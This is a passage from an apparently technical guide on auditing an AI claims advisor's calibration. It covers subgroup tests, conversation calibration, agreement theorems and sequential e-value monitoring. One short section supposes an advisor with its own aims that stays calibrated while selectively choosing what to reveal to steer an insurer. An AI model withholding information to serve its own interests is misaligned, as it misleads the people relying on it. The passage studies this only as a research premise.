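Here s is the group's standard error and τ is the standard deviation of the true gaps across groups. The auditor estimates τ from how much more the measured gaps vary than chance would explain. If τ is 0.05, w is 0.23 and the pooled gap is 0.071, with a rough 95% interval from −0.015 to 0.157. Large groups have small standard errors, so pooling hardly changes their gaps.

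Pooling assumes that nothing known in advance sets the group apart from the others, which is doubtful for high-stakes claims. With the same τ, pooling would reduce their gap from 0.15 to about 0.09, mostly by drawing on claims where the advisor does well. The auditor should report the unpooled figure for any group she singled out because of its stakes, and use pooling for the many small groups she has no particular reason to suspect.

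Some groups are too small for any method. Showing at the 2.5% level that an advisor stating 0.95 is right more than 90% of the time takes at least 36 cases, even if every recommendation was right, because 0.9³⁵ is slightly above 0.025. A calibrated advisor would get 36 in a row right only 16% of the time. For a smaller group, the audit report should state "too few cases for a verdict" and give the counts and the interval. "No problem found" would be misleading, since the audit had no chance of clearing the group. Guy and colleagues suggest a minimum group size of about ten, but that minimum only keeps their measure from being mostly noise.

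### Groups that nobody named

A list of groups made in advance can miss the group that matters. Guy and colleagues generate groups automatically. They pick a column of the data at random, keep the cases above or below its median, and repeat until about ten cases remain. Each set of cases kept along the way counts as a group. This can produce thousands of overlapping groups, and a Bonferroni correction would then be very strict. The auditor can instead simulate records from a calibrated advisor, note the largest group statistic in each, and compare these with the largest from the real record.

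Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2023), in *Is this model reliable for everyone?*, test directly whether any badly calibrated group exists. Their null hypothesis is that no kind of case has a gap larger than a tolerance δ. To test for overconfidence, the auditor proceeds as follows:

1. Split the audit table at random into a training part and a test part.
2. On the training part, fit several models that predict from the context columns and the stated confidence how far the advisor's overconfidence exceeds δ. Call the prediction ĝ.
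3. Sort the cases in the test part by ĝ, highest first.
4. Go down the list, adding (vᵢ − δ − yᵢ) × ĝᵢ for each case with a positive ĝ, and note the highest total reached. Do this for each model and keep the largest result.
5. Simulate new outcomes for the test part as if each recommendation had a chance of exactly v − δ of being right, and repeat step 4 on them. Reject the null hypothesis if the real result is larger than 95% of the simulated ones.

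If a model has roughly located a badly calibrated group, that group's cases come first in the list. The total climbs over these cases, then levels off or falls once the list reaches the well-calibrated ones. A steep early climb suggests a small group with a large gap. Statisticians call this a cumulative sum (CUSUM) test, and factories use similar charts to detect when a machine has gone out of adjustment.

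The split is essential because a flexible model can always find a group with many errors in the data used to fit it. If the model has only picked up chance patterns, that group will have no more errors in the test part than chance would give it. For independent cases, Feng and colleagues prove that the false-alarm rate stays within its limit at any sample size, however poor the fitted models are. Adding more models reduces power only slightly, so they recommend trying several types. In their simulations, random forests (averages of many decision trees) were poor at finding the errors of another random forest, while a different type of model did better.

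Splitting the data also reduces the test's power. Suppose the test part contains half of the insurer's high-stakes claims at 0.95, with 24 of 30 right, and a model has picked out exactly this group. An advisor at the limit of the 0.05 tolerance would make six or more errors in 30 cases 7.3% of the time, so the test would not reject. When the auditor named the group in advance and used all 60 cases, the corresponding probability was 1.5%. Cross-validation recovers some of the lost power by using every case in turn for training and testing, but its false-alarm rate is guaranteed only in large samples.

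Feng and colleagues tried the test on a random forest that predicted whether patients of a San Francisco hospital would die within a year. They trained the model on 250,000 patients and audited it on samples of 4,000 to 8,000, with a tolerance of 0.025. The test's rejection rate for underestimated risk reached 100%, more than five times that of the other methods. To find out which patients were responsible, they shuffled one column of the data at a time and measured how far the test statistic fell. Age and predicted risk mattered most, and a plot by age showed that the model underestimated the risk for patients under 60 whose predicted risk was above 40%.

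Dominique, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking*, applied the same test to ADAE, a program that had won a competition for detecting melanoma. ADAE ranked malignant lesions above benign ones in 94% of pairs for patients under 50 and 95% for older patients. Yet the test found that it both overestimated and underestimated risk on each of two data sets, and age was the patient feature that contributed most to these errors. But they set the tolerance to zero, and one data set had 10,982 images, so the test results show little about how large the errors were.

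A rejection shows only that some badly calibrated group exists. The shuffling and the plots suggest which group it is, and the auditor should then name that group and test its calibration on new cases. A failure to reject doesn't show that every group is well calibrated, because the models can find only groups that the audit table's columns describe. If the table doesn't record the customer's language, for example, the models won't find a calibration gap among customers who write in a second language.

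### Conversations as the sampling units

Feng and colleagues' guarantee assumes independent cases, but the insurer's cases are grouped into conversations, so they may not be independent. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, October 2026) addresses this problem for language models that give several answers to the same prompt. The insurer would group cases by conversation instead of by prompt.

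They start from an example in which every answer has a confidence of 0.8 and 80% are right, but all the wrong ones confuse minutes with hours. The ECE is zero, though anyone who looked at the type of question could predict the errors. They test for such patterns by multiplying the errors y − v of two answers and weighting the product by a kernel, a function that measures how similar the answers' features are. The weighted products average zero if the errors are unrelated to the features, and the average is positive if similar answers tend to err in the same direction. The debiased squared error from the section on bins works the same way, but counts two answers as similar if they are in the same bin.

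Two answers to one prompt often share a mistake even when the model is calibrated, so their product would be positive for the wrong reason. The test therefore averages within each prompt and multiplies only across different prompts:

statistic = [1/(J(J − 1))] Σ_{j≠l} ⟨ζⱼ, ζₗ⟩.

J is the number of prompts, ζⱼ is the average of error times features over the answers to prompt j, and ⟨ζⱼ, ζₗ⟩ is the similarity-weighted product for two prompts. To get a p-value, the auditor subtracts the overall average from each ζⱼ, multiplies the result by a random number from a normal distribution, and recalculates the statistic. She repeats this 1,999 times and checks how often the recalculated statistic is at least as large as the original.

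Dey and colleagues measured the test's power in simulations with two confidence values, 0.35 and 0.65, and two equally common groups. The advisor was right more often than stated in one group and less often by the same amount in the other, so the errors cancelled at each confidence value. The table gives the share of 2,000 runs in which the test rejected at the 5% level.

| Hidden error in each group | 100 prompts | 500 prompts | 2,000 prompts |
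|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 12.65% | 44.45% | 97.90% |
| 10 points | 36.25% | 97.35% | 100% |
| 20 points | 94.75% | 100% | 100% |

A test that used only the stated confidence rejected calibration in about 5% of runs throughout, as it should when the errors cancel. In seven set-ups with a calibrated model, the kernel test gave false alarms in 4.85% to 5.90% of runs. The set-ups included prompts with eight answers that usually shared one outcome. For audits with few prompts, Dey and colleagues recommend exact calculations or random sign changes where possible, instead of the normally distributed random numbers.

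"Hidden" here means that the confidence does not reveal the error. The test received the group labels, so the table does not show how well it would find a group that nobody had recorded. A variant that learned where the errors were from 500 extra labelled prompts found the 5-point error in 14.75%, 46.80% and 88.80% of runs. Testing only the difference between the two groups found it in 19.40%, 65.40% and 99.80%. Even with the right columns in its table, the insurer would probably need more than 400 conversations to detect a hidden 5-point error reliably. Errors near 0.95 are easier to detect than errors at 0.35 or 0.65, though, because outcomes vary less there.

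Dey and colleagues used a different method, forming groups with decision trees and then testing them on fresh prompts. They found a real group that they had not anticipated. It contained 510 answers from a small Qwen model with an average confidence of 0.92, of which about 1% were right. All 20 of the long answers they inspected had reached a limit of 1,024 tokens (pieces of words) before coming to a conclusion. Flagging answers of exactly that length picks out almost the same group, so an auditor who knows about the problem can define the group in advance. Answer length is easy to add to an audit table.

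### Learning a multicalibrated predictor and auditing one

Developers who find a group where the advisor is poorly calibrated may want to build a predictor that is calibrated in every group, but this can take much more data than ordinary calibration. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* proves that learning a predictor with a multicalibration error of at most ε takes about 1/ε³ cases, ignoring logarithmic factors, when the number of groups may grow as ε shrinks. Ordinary calibration takes about 1/ε², because a predictor that always outputs the base rate is calibrated, and learning it means estimating a single average. That predictor is not enough for a demanding set of groups. In the proof, the learner has to estimate the chance of being right to within about ε for roughly 1/ε kinds of case, and each kind needs about 1/ε² cases.

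Halving ε multiplies the data needed by eight instead of four. If the number of groups is fixed, the data needed grows as 1/ε² again, but the constant can be large. Ten overlapping groups can divide the cases into as many as 1,024 combinations, and the simplest method estimates a separate average for each.

An auditor only has to measure the error of an advisor that already exists. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) analyses this task for large collections of groups, such as all those that a small decision tree could define. For an advisor with m confidence values, about (d + m)/ε² cases are enough to estimate the multicalibration error to within ε, where d measures how varied the collection is. Auditing can be computationally harder than learning, because the auditor has to find the group with the largest total error without knowing whether that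 group is over- or underconfident at each value. There are 2^m possible patterns of direction, so the insurer's five values require 32 searches, each a standard machine-learning problem. An advisor with 100 values would require 2^100 searches, which is infeasible. Okoroafor proves that, under a standard assumption in computer science, no fast method can closely approximate the error for every collection of groups.

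Swap multicalibration is a stricter requirement but easier to compute, because the auditor may choose a different group at each confidence value. She needs only two searches per value, or ten in total for the insurer, though the number of cases she needs rises to about md/ε².

An auditor with a short list of named groups does not need any of these searches, because she can calculate each group's gaps directly. This can also take much less data. The high-stakes claims at 0.95 contribute only 0.009 to the multicalibration error, and for ε = 0.009, 1/ε² is about 12,000 and 1/ε³ is about 1.4 million, before any constants. With a column for stakes in its audit table, the insurer needed 60 cases to see that its advisor was overconfident about these claims.

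## Checking calibration within a conversation

The groups so far were based on facts about the claim, the customer or the advisor's answer. A transcript also shows what the reviewer said before the advisor answered, which a list of confidences and outcomes leaves out. Her view may reflect information that the advisor lacks, such as her impression of the customer from a phone call. If the advisor weighs her view properly, its stated confidence should be accurate both when she already leaned toward its answer and when she did not.

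Suppose the insurer's reviewer types her first view before the advisor replies. The 300 recommendations at 0.85 then split as follows:

| Reviewer's first view | Cases | Expected right | Proved right | Share right | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the advisor's | 200 | 170 | 168 | 0.84 | −0.4 |
| Opposite | 100 | 85 | 69 | 0.69 | −4.5 |
| All | 300 | 255 | 237 | 0.79 | −2.9 |

When it stated 0.85 confidence, the advisor gave 18 fewer right answers than expected, and 16 of those 18 were in the 100 cases where the reviewer had just disagreed with it. A calibrated advisor would do that badly in 100 cases only about 4 times in 100,000. After adjusting for related errors with a design effect of 1.3, z is still −3.9. The advisor states 0.85 whether or not the reviewer has just disagreed, so it ignores the information in her disagreement.

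If the advisor lowered its stated confidence to 0.79 in all 300 cases, it would be calibrated on average. The reviewer would then check every claim, and her loss would fall only from 315 units to 300. If the advisor instead stated 0.84 after agreement and 0.69 after disagreement, she would check only the 100 disputed claims and miss 32 errors among the other 200, for a loss of 260.

### Conversation calibration

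Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, give this stricter requirement a formal definition. Each day brings a new case, about which an advisor and a person know different things. They take turns stating a probability for the same event until their numbers are within a chosen distance of each other, and then both learn the outcome. The advisor is conversation calibrated if, for every round k in which it speaks and every pair of values v and u,

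Σ 1[advisor states v in round k] × 1[person stated u in round k − 1] × (v − y) = 0.

The sum covers the days whose conversation reached round k, and 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. For example, across the cases where the person said 0.40 and the advisor then answered 0.70, the event must happen 70% of the time. The advisor's condition is a form of multicalibration in which the person's last statement defines the groups. The person's condition is the same with the roles swapped.

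The definition does not require the advisor to be calibrated given the whole conversation. A perfect reasoner would meet that standard too, but hardly any two conversations are alike, so no auditor could test it. The formal version groups the person's statements into ranges and allows the advisor a small calibration error within each range and round.

The advisor's and reviewer's probabilities must refer to the same event. If the advisor is 85% sure a claim is invalid, it assigns a 15% probability to the claim being valid. A reviewer who is 70% sure the claim is valid therefore differs from the advisor by 55 points, not 15.

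### The decision version

Many people would rather say what they would do than give a probability. For them, Collina and colleagues define a version that uses only the action each party recommends. For each pair of actions, the advisor's average prediction must equal the average outcome across the cases where the person proposed the first action and the advisor then recommended the second, which may be the same. With A possible actions, there are at most A² pairs in each round. If the reviewer and the advisor can each propose to pay, reject or investigate, there are nine pairs, however many confidence values the advisor uses.

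The advisor and reviewer need to exchange only actions, but the auditor needs the advisor's predictions to calculate the gaps. If the advisor doesn't show the reviewer any numbers, the operator has to log them separately. Merging all the confidence levels that lead to the same action also means that opposite errors could cancel. For example, the reviewer skips the check at both 0.85 and 0.95, so overconfidence at one level could hide underconfidence at the other.

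### What the conditions guarantee

In 1976, Robert Aumann proved that two perfectly rational people who start from the same beliefs cannot knowingly disagree about a probability. Collina and colleagues replace perfect rationality with conversation calibration. If both parties satisfy it, then over a long enough series of days they come within ε of each other on all but a share δ of the days, after at most

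1/(ε²δ)

rounds. Their predictions also become more accurate as the conversation goes on.

The proof tracks the average squared error (the Brier score). Suppose the reviewer gives a claim a 0.60 chance of being valid and the advisor answers 0.80. If the advisor is conversation calibrated, 80% of such claims are valid. The reviewer's average squared error is then 0.8 × 0.4² + 0.2 × 0.6² = 0.20, and the advisor's is 0.16. The difference, 0.04, equals (0.80 − 0.60)², and the same rule holds for every pair of values.

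Whenever the two still differ by more than ε on at least a fraction δ of days, the next calibrated answer lowers the average squared error by at least ε²δ. That error starts at 1 or less and cannot fall below 0, so there can be at most 1/(ε²δ) such rounds.

For actions, the limit is 1/(εδ) + 1 rounds. The parties agree when each thinks the other's action is at most ε worse than the best one, with payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1. The proof tracks the person's payoff, which rises by at least ε for each case still in dispute. The limit is lower because the payoff grows in proportion to the disagreement, not to its square. The insurer's losses run from 0 to 5 units, so an ε of 0.1 corresponds to half a unit. Where the reviewer disagreed at 0.85, a calibrated advisor would state 0.69. It would then expect skipping the check to cost 1.55 units, compared with 1 for doing it. The difference is just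 over half a unit, so the advisor would count as disagreeing with a reviewer who wanted to skip.

These limits are far too high to be much use for real conversations. With ε and δ both at 0.1, they are 1,000 rounds for probabilities and 101 for actions. In ten rounds, the first theorem guarantees only that the parties come within 0.4 of each other on 37.5% of days. When both parties use a calibration method that Collina and colleagues recommend, the theorem also requires on the order of 1/(ε⁶δ³) days, or a billion in this example, and the limit on rounds doubles. The gain per round is more informative. If the parties are more than 0.1 apart in half of all cases, a calibrated answer must improve the Brier score by at least 0.005.

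Two parties can also agree without having pooled what they know. Suppose a claim is valid exactly when two documents carry the same code, 0 or 1, and each code is equally likely. The reviewer sees one document and the advisor sees the other. Both give the claim a probability of 0.50, so they agree at once and are perfectly calibrated, although they could have settled the claim by comparing codes.

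### What an auditor can check

An auditor can check the advisor's condition from the transcripts and outcomes alone. She needs every number the advisor stated, not just the last, and the round in which it stated each one. She can also compare the Brier score of the advisor's answers with that of the reviewer's statements just before them. If the answers are clearly less accurate than the statements they reply to, the advisor is not conversation calibrated, because this step of the proof requires only the advisor to be calibrated.

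The full theorem requires much more, above all that the reviewer is conversation calibrated too. Suppose that in the 100 disputed cases where the advisor said 0.85, the reviewer had given its recommendations a 0.30 chance of being right. After hearing the advisor's number, a calibrated reviewer would move to 0.69, the share that proved right. If she stays at 0.30, the average squared error rises from 0.24 for the advisor's number to 0.37 for hers, so her reply undoes the progress. An auditor can test her calibration the same way as the advisor's, but only if she states probabilities, and few reviewers do. The theorem also assumes that the two keep talking until they agree, but real conversations often end because the reviewer has run out of time.

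A poor advisor can also pass the check. Collina and colleagues show how to make any model conversation-calibrated. The model gives its usual first answer, and later answers come from calibration routines, with a separate routine for each round and each range of the person's statements. Each routine uses only past outcomes from the same round and range, so the later answers use nothing specific to the new case.

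A simpler pair of figures shows whether the advisor corrects the reviewer more often than it misleads her. In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) study an AI that revises a person's list of possible answers. They want the AI to rarely remove the right answer if it is on the list, and to usually add it if it is missing. The insurer's reviewer gives a single verdict, so her list has one entry. At 0.85, her first view was right in 199 cases, and the advisor contradicted it in 31 (16%). She was wrong in 101 cases, and the advisor had the right answer in 69 (68%). These figures concern verdicts, not confidence, so they supplement the calibration check. Noorani and colleagues also note that people adjust what they propose as they learn the AI's habits, so a reviewer's disagreement may not mean the same thing a year later.

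### When the cells get thin

Each round has its own cells, and fewer conversations reach the later rounds. Suppose the reviewer objected to 300 of the insurer's 1,000 recommendations and got a second answer, then objected to 60 of the second answers and got a third. If the auditor sorts the reviewer's statements into five ranges and the advisor uses five confidence values, each round has 25 cells.

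| Advisor's answer | Cases | Average per cell, 25 cells | Average per cell, 4 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 40 | 250 |
| Second | 300 | 12 | 75 |
| Third | 60 | 2.4 | 15 |

Detecting 10 points of overconfidence at a stated 0.90 takes 86 independent cases, so 25 cells are too many even for the first answers. Using two actions for each party, as in the decision version, leaves four cells. The auditor can then combine the second and third answers, which gives an average of 90 answers per cell. The 60 recommendations with a third answer appear twice with the same outcome, so she should treat each conversation as a cluster. As with subgroups, she should choose the merged cells in advance and correct for how many there are.

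Merged cells can hide opposite gaps, so it helps to have a test that uses all the cases without forming cells. One such statistic is

D = (1/n) Σ (vᵢ − uᵢ)(vᵢ − yᵢ),

where uᵢ is the reviewer's last stated probability that the recommendation is right. If the advisor is conversation calibrated, D averages zero. A positive D means that the outcomes tended to fall on the reviewer's side of the advisor's number, so the advisor gave her view too little weight. A negative D means that it gave in to her too easily.

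The insurer's reviewer gave only a verdict, so the auditor has to fix scores in advance, say 0.70 when she leaned the same way and 0.30 when she leaned the other way. For the 300 cases at 0.85,

D = (200 × 0.15 × 0.01 + 100 × 0.55 × 0.16)/300 = 0.030.

The standard error for a calibrated advisor is √Σ(vᵢ − uᵢ)²vᵢ(1 − vᵢ)/n = 0.007, so z is 4.3 if the cases are independent. Badly chosen scores would reduce the test's power but not cause extra false alarms. D can still miss errors unrelated to the size and direction of the disagreement, so it does not replace the table of cells.

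### Advisors with aims of their own

The agreement theorems apply to parties who report what they believe. But an advisor that wants the insurer to pay more claims might stay calibrated while choosing what to reveal. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) describe agreement protocols as suited to cooperative agents, and ask what happens when a user consults several advisors, each pursuing its own interests.

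In their model, every provider first commits to a conversation rule, much as a company releases a model with fixed weights. The user knows these rules, talks to the advisors in the way that serves her best, and then acts. Her payoff and each provider's payoff depend on her action and on the true state of the world. The main condition is that some weighted average of the providers' payoffs comes close to her own:

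|Σ wᵢUᵢ(a, s) + c − u(a, s)| ≤ ε for every action a and state s.

Here u is the user's payoff, Uᵢ is provider i's payoff, the weights wᵢ are non-negative and add up to 1, and c is any constant. No single provider has to share the user's aims. Suppose two providers have the same payoff as the insurer, except that one gains an extra 0.2 whenever the insurer pays a claim and the other gains an extra 0.2 whenever it refuses one. The average of their payoffs differs from the insurer's payoff only by a constant, so ε is zero. If both gained 0.2 from payment, their biases would not cancel, and ε would be 0.1.

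The first result also requires that a perfectly aligned advisor could lead the user to the best action given everything that she and the advisors know. Then, in every Nash equilibrium (where no provider can gain by changing only its own rule), her expected payoff is at most 2ε below what she would get from that perfectly aligned advisor. This is because any provider could switch to the perfectly aligned advisor's rule, but in equilibrium none would gain from doing so. The average of their payoffs, weighted by wᵢ, is close to the user's own payoff, so she could not gain much from the switch either.

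A second result holds even if the aligned advisor teaches her only approximately how good each action is. But it requires her to report her beliefs honestly and to choose better actions with higher probability, rather than always taking the best. What she knows and what the advisors know must also overlap in a way that makes each less valuable once she has the other, which rules out the example of the two documents. With two possible actions, the published bound guarantees nothing until the conversation has run for more than a billion rounds.

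In the third result, which is closer to how a company buys software, the user evaluates all the advisors and then deals only with the one that serves her best. The 2ε guarantee then holds in every equilibrium, without the extra condition on what an aligned advisor could teach her. An insurer that tries out several advisors before signing a contract is in roughly this position, provided the trial shows how each would perform in use.

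Collina and colleagues tested the averaging condition with 100 rewordings of one prompt, each standing in for a provider. The best weighted average had a squared error 52% lower than the best single rewording on ethical judgements and 71% lower on film ratings, which supports the idea that a mixture can match a person better than any one model does. However, the experiment measured average error, while the theorem limits the largest error over all actions and states. Rewordings of one prompt may also differ less than competing companies do. In small simulated markets with up to six providers, the user's payoff never fell below the theoretical bound, and adding a second provider usually raised the payoff considerably.

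The results assume that the providers have reached an equilibrium and cannot change their rules during use. They also assume that users draw correct conclusions from what they hear and all want the same thing. A calibration audit cannot confirm the averaging condition, because the audit table holds confidences and outcomes but not the providers' payoffs. Collina and colleagues leave open how to audit a real market for this condition.

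## Monitoring calibration as decisions arrive

The insurer's audit ended undecided, so the natural next step is to collect more cases and test again, though every extra test gives a calibrated advisor another chance to fail through bad luck. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis of trial data*, recall a table that McPherson published for clinical researchers. It shows that testing the accumulating data ten times, each time at the 5% level, raises the false-alarm rate to nearly 20%. Weekly tests for a year would raise it to about 32% if each week brings the same number of cases. *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* (2016) points out that the rate approaches 100% if testing has no end date.

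McPherson's remedy was a stricter limit for each test. With ten tests, a limit of 1.07% instead of 5% brings the overall false-alarm rate back to 5%. That suits an insurer that audits on ten dates fixed in advance, but it doesn't cover an eleventh test or one that a manager orders after a run of complaints.

Other methods let the auditor check the data as often as she likes. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) compares one such method with an ordinary test in 1,000 simulated surveys where the true effect was zero. Both tests ran after every ten respondents, from 100 to 2,500. The ordinary test's false-alarm rate rose far above 5%, while the anytime-valid test's rate stayed below 5% throughout.

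### Betting against the advisor

An e-value measures the evidence against a hypothesis as the winnings from a bet. Henzi, Puke and colleagues (2022), in *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test*, give the form for yes-or-no outcomes. The auditor starts with an imaginary capital of 1. Before each outcome, she chooses q, an alternative to the advisor's stated confidence v. If the recommendation proves right, she multiplies her capital by q/v. If it proves wrong, she multiplies it by (1 − q)/(1 − v). If the advisor is calibrated, the expected multiplier is

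v × q/v + (1 − v) × (1 − q)/(1 − v) = q + (1 − q) = 1.

So she cannot expect to gain, whatever q she chooses. But if the advisor is overconfident and q is only slightly below v, her capital tends to grow.

If the advisor is calibrated, the chance that her capital *ever* reaches 1/a is at most a. To see why, suppose she stops betting as soon as it does. Her expected capital is still at most 1, because every bet was fair. If p is the chance of reaching 1/a, those wins alone contribute at least p/a to her expected capital. So p/a is at most 1, and p is at most a. For a 5% test, she can therefore check her capital after every case and reject calibration as soon as it reaches 20.

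Take the insurer's 200 cases at 0.95, and suppose the auditor chose q = 0.90 in advance. Each right recommendation multiplies her capital by 0.90/0.95 = 0.947, and each wrong one by 0.10/0.05 = 2. With 180 right and 20 wrong, she ends with

0.947¹⁸⁰ × 2²⁰ ≈ 62,

using the unrounded 0.947. This is above 20, so she rejects calibration. If the errors were evenly spaced, she would have done so after about 150 cases.

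She can also bet on all 1,000 cases in the record. If she always sets q five points below the stated confidence, she ends with capital of about 1,700. Her capital grows by a factor of about 2,700 on the 500 cases at 0.85 and 0.95, and shrinks by about a third on the other 500.

Readers who prefer p-values can use one divided by the highest capital so far, which is at most 1/62 = 0.016 for the cases at 0.95. This is an "always valid" p-value, as defined in *Always Valid Inference* (Johari and Pekelis, 2015), so people can check it at any time.

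### Choosing q

The auditor must choose q before she sees the outcome. Otherwise she could set q = 1 for each right recommendation and q = 0 for each wrong one. Her average multiplier would then be v × 1/v + (1 − v) × 1/(1 − v) = 2 even against a calibrated advisor, so her expected capital would double with every case.

An honest but poor choice of q leaves her with less evidence. The table shows her final capital for several values of q, first for all 200 cases at 0.95 and then for the 60 high-stakes claims among them, 48 of which were right.

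| q | All 200 cases | 60 high-stakes claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.04 | 4,400 |
| 0.85 | 7 | 2,600 |
| 0.90 | 62 | 310 |
| 0.97 | 0.002 | 0.006 |
| Capital split equally among 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90 | 23 | 2,400 |
| Capital split equally among all four | 17 | 1,800 |

With q = 0.80, she loses almost everything on the 200 cases, even though the advisor was overconfident. She had bet on a gap of 15 points, and the actual gap of 5 is closer to 0 than to 15. The 62 also makes the method look better than it usually would, because q = 0.90 happens to equal the share of cases the advisor got right, the best possible value in hindsight.

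She protects herself against a bad guess by using a mixture, dividing the starting capital equally among several values of q, running each bet separately and adding up the results. The combined bet is still fair. With three values, the total is always at least a third of what the best one would have earned alone. Adding q = 0.97 would also let her detect underconfidence, but here it would lower the total from 23 to 17, which is no longer enough to reject.

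She can also learn q from earlier cases. One rule sets q to the share of right cases so far, after adding half a right case and half a wrong one so that q is never 0 or 1. On the 200 cases, this rule ends with a capital of only 3.5 because the early bets use very little data. The order of the outcomes doesn't affect this result.

In *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021) place no bets on the first ten cases and hold back part of the capital from each later bet when they learn the alternative. They take these precautions because capital that falls to zero can never recover, however badly the advisor does afterwards. If the advisor states a confidence of exactly 1 and is wrong, the capital becomes infinite, since a calibrated advisor would never be wrong at that level.

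### Evidence per case

If the advisor states 0.95 and is right 90% of the time, a bet with q = 0.90 takes about 160 cases on average to reach 20. A one-sided test on a sample fixed in advance needs roughly the same number for an 80% chance of detecting the problem. But the bet's waiting time varies a lot, so it needs about 230 cases for an 80% chance of reaching 20. Being able to check the results at any time therefore requires about 40% more cases, even with the ideal q.

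The bet can save time when the advisor is much worse than expected. If the advisor is right only 80% of the time, the same bet reaches 20 after about 35 cases on average. An auditor with a fixed sample would have to wait for all 160 cases.

Henzi and colleagues compared an e-value test with the ordinary Hosmer-Lemeshow test on simulated records of 1,024 to 8,192 cases. When the forecasts were calibrated, the ordinary test rejected calibration in 4.5% to 6.2% of the records and the e-value test in at most 1%. The e-value test was less likely to detect real miscalibration, partly because it used some of the data to estimate q. With the true probabilities as q, it detected miscalibration about as often as the ordinary test. The researchers conclude that choosing q is the main practical difficulty.

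They do not consider the lower power a serious problem, because people often use the Hosmer-Lemeshow test on very large data sets. But that reason doesn't apply to an insurer with 60 high-stakes claims.

### When outcomes depend on each other

The betting argument requires each stated confidence to be right given all earlier confidences and outcomes, but the cases need not be independent. Errors may come in waves, for example when a new type of fraud appears, provided that the advisor lowers its confidence as soon as earlier outcomes reveal the problem. An advisor that keeps stating 0.95 during the wave fails this condition, even if a long run of easy claims later brings its overall accuracy back to 95%.

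Recommendations from the same conversation are harder to handle because their errors may be related and the advisor sees no outcomes between them to learn from. Multiplying the bets could count one mistake several times.

The auditor can instead average the multipliers within each conversation and multiply only the averages. An average of fair bets is fair even when their outcomes are related. With q = 0.90 at a stated 0.95, two errors in one conversation double her capital instead of quadrupling it. The calculation that gave 62 multiplied the multipliers from all 200 cases, so it assumes that errors within a conversation are unrelated.

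### When outcomes arrive late

The insurer may wait 180 days for an outcome, and by then the advisor has made many more recommendations. It cannot be expected to learn from outcomes that nobody knew when it gave its advice. Suppose six recommendations at 0.95 are open at the same time and depend on the same unsettled legal question, so that all six will prove right or all six wrong. The advisor can be perfectly calibrated, with a 95% chance that all six are right. But with q = 0.90, the expected product of the six multipliers is

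0.95 × 0.947⁶ + 0.05 × 2⁶ = 3.9,

when it should be 1. The bets are no longer fair, and the 5% limit on false alarms no longer holds.

Arnold and colleagues deal with this by splitting the record into separate series. If forecasts are monthly and their outcomes arrive h months later, there are h series. The first contains months 1, 1 + h, 1 + 2h and so on, and the second contains months 2, 2 + h, 2 + 2h and so on. Within a series, each outcome is known before the next forecast, so the auditor can multiply as usual. She then averages the h results.

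That average is a valid e-value on a date fixed in advance, but she can't stop and reject as soon as it reaches 20. For continuous monitoring, she averages the highest value that each series has reached so far and rejects only if the result is at least e × ln(h)/a, where e is 2.718. With a lag of six months (h = 6), the threshold for a 5% test (a = 0.05) is 97 instead of 20.

*Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (Grob, Daniele and Ziegel, 2026) applied this method to inflation forecasts for the United States, the euro area and Switzerland. Each forecast gives a probability for every possible inflation rate, and the bets test whether the actual rates are spread across the forecast range as those probabilities imply. One of the simplest forecasting methods, based on a rolling mean of past inflation, was clearly miscalibrated for the United States at every forecast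 horizon.

| Forecast horizon | Forecasts per series, approximately | Limit for a 5% test | Highest e-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 470 | 20 | 2 × 10³⁴ |
| 3 months | 156 | 60 | 4 × 10¹³ |
| 6 months | 78 | 97 | 3 million |
| 12 months | 38 | 135 | 3,500 |

At twelve months, each series is short and needs its own estimated alternative, so evidence builds up slowly. This loss of power may not explain the whole drop, because a forecast for next year can be miscalibrated differently from one for next month.

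The loss matters more for subtler errors. A forecast of no change in inflation reached only 40 at twelve months, well below the limit. A fixed-sample test gave a p-value of 0.003, but that test treats overlapping forecasts as independent, which probably makes its p-value too small. Severe errors were still easy to detect. One of the more complex models was so overconfident that it reached 5 × 10³⁶ at twelve months, mostly because of the 2008 financial crisis.

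Grob and colleagues also show why a falling e-value does not mean that calibration has improved. One US model's one-month forecasts were too cautious in the 1990s, and the e-value rose to nearly 100,000. In the early 2000s the forecasts became too confident, but the e-value fell because the bets were still on excessive caution.

Splitting the record would not work for the insurer. With 1,000 recommendations a year and a 180-day wait, about 500 are open at any time, so each series would contain about two cases. The auditor can instead assume that errors in different conversations are unrelated. Late outcomes are then not a problem, and she can multiply across conversations as before. She should still enter every case 180 days after the advice, in the order the advisor gave it. If she entered outcomes as they came in, and customers complained about wrong decisions before anyone confirmed the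 right ones, a calibrated advisor would look overconfident.

### A running interval for the gap

A large e-value shows that the advisor is miscalibrated, but not by how much. To judge whether the gap exceeds the tolerance, the auditor needs an interval that stays valid when she checks it after every case. A 95% confidence sequence gives one interval after each case, and in at least 95% of audits *all* of these intervals contain the true gap at the time. Each ordinary 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true gap, but the chance that at least one misses it keeps growing as cases arrive.

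The same kind of bet can produce a confidence sequence. Henzi and colleagues show that the multiplier can also be written as 1 + λ(v − y), where λ sets the size and direction of the bet. To test whether the gap is some other value g, the auditor uses 1 + λ(v − y − g), with λ small enough that the multiplier can't go negative. This bet is fair if the true gap is g in every case. She runs it for every possible g and keeps the values for which her capital has never reached 20.

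For large samples, spreading the capital over many values of λ leads to a simple approximate formula. The interval extends on each side of the measured gap by

s × √[(1 + m/n)(2 ln(1/a) + ln(1 + n/m))],

where s is the usual standard error after n cases, and a is 0.05 for a 95% sequence. The auditor fixes m in advance, at about one eighth of the number of cases for which she wants the interval to be narrowest in relation to s. If she chooses 1,000 cases, m is 125, and at that point the interval extends 3.04 standard errors each way. An ordinary interval extends 1.96, and one adjusted for ten planned looks by McPherson's limit extends 2.55.

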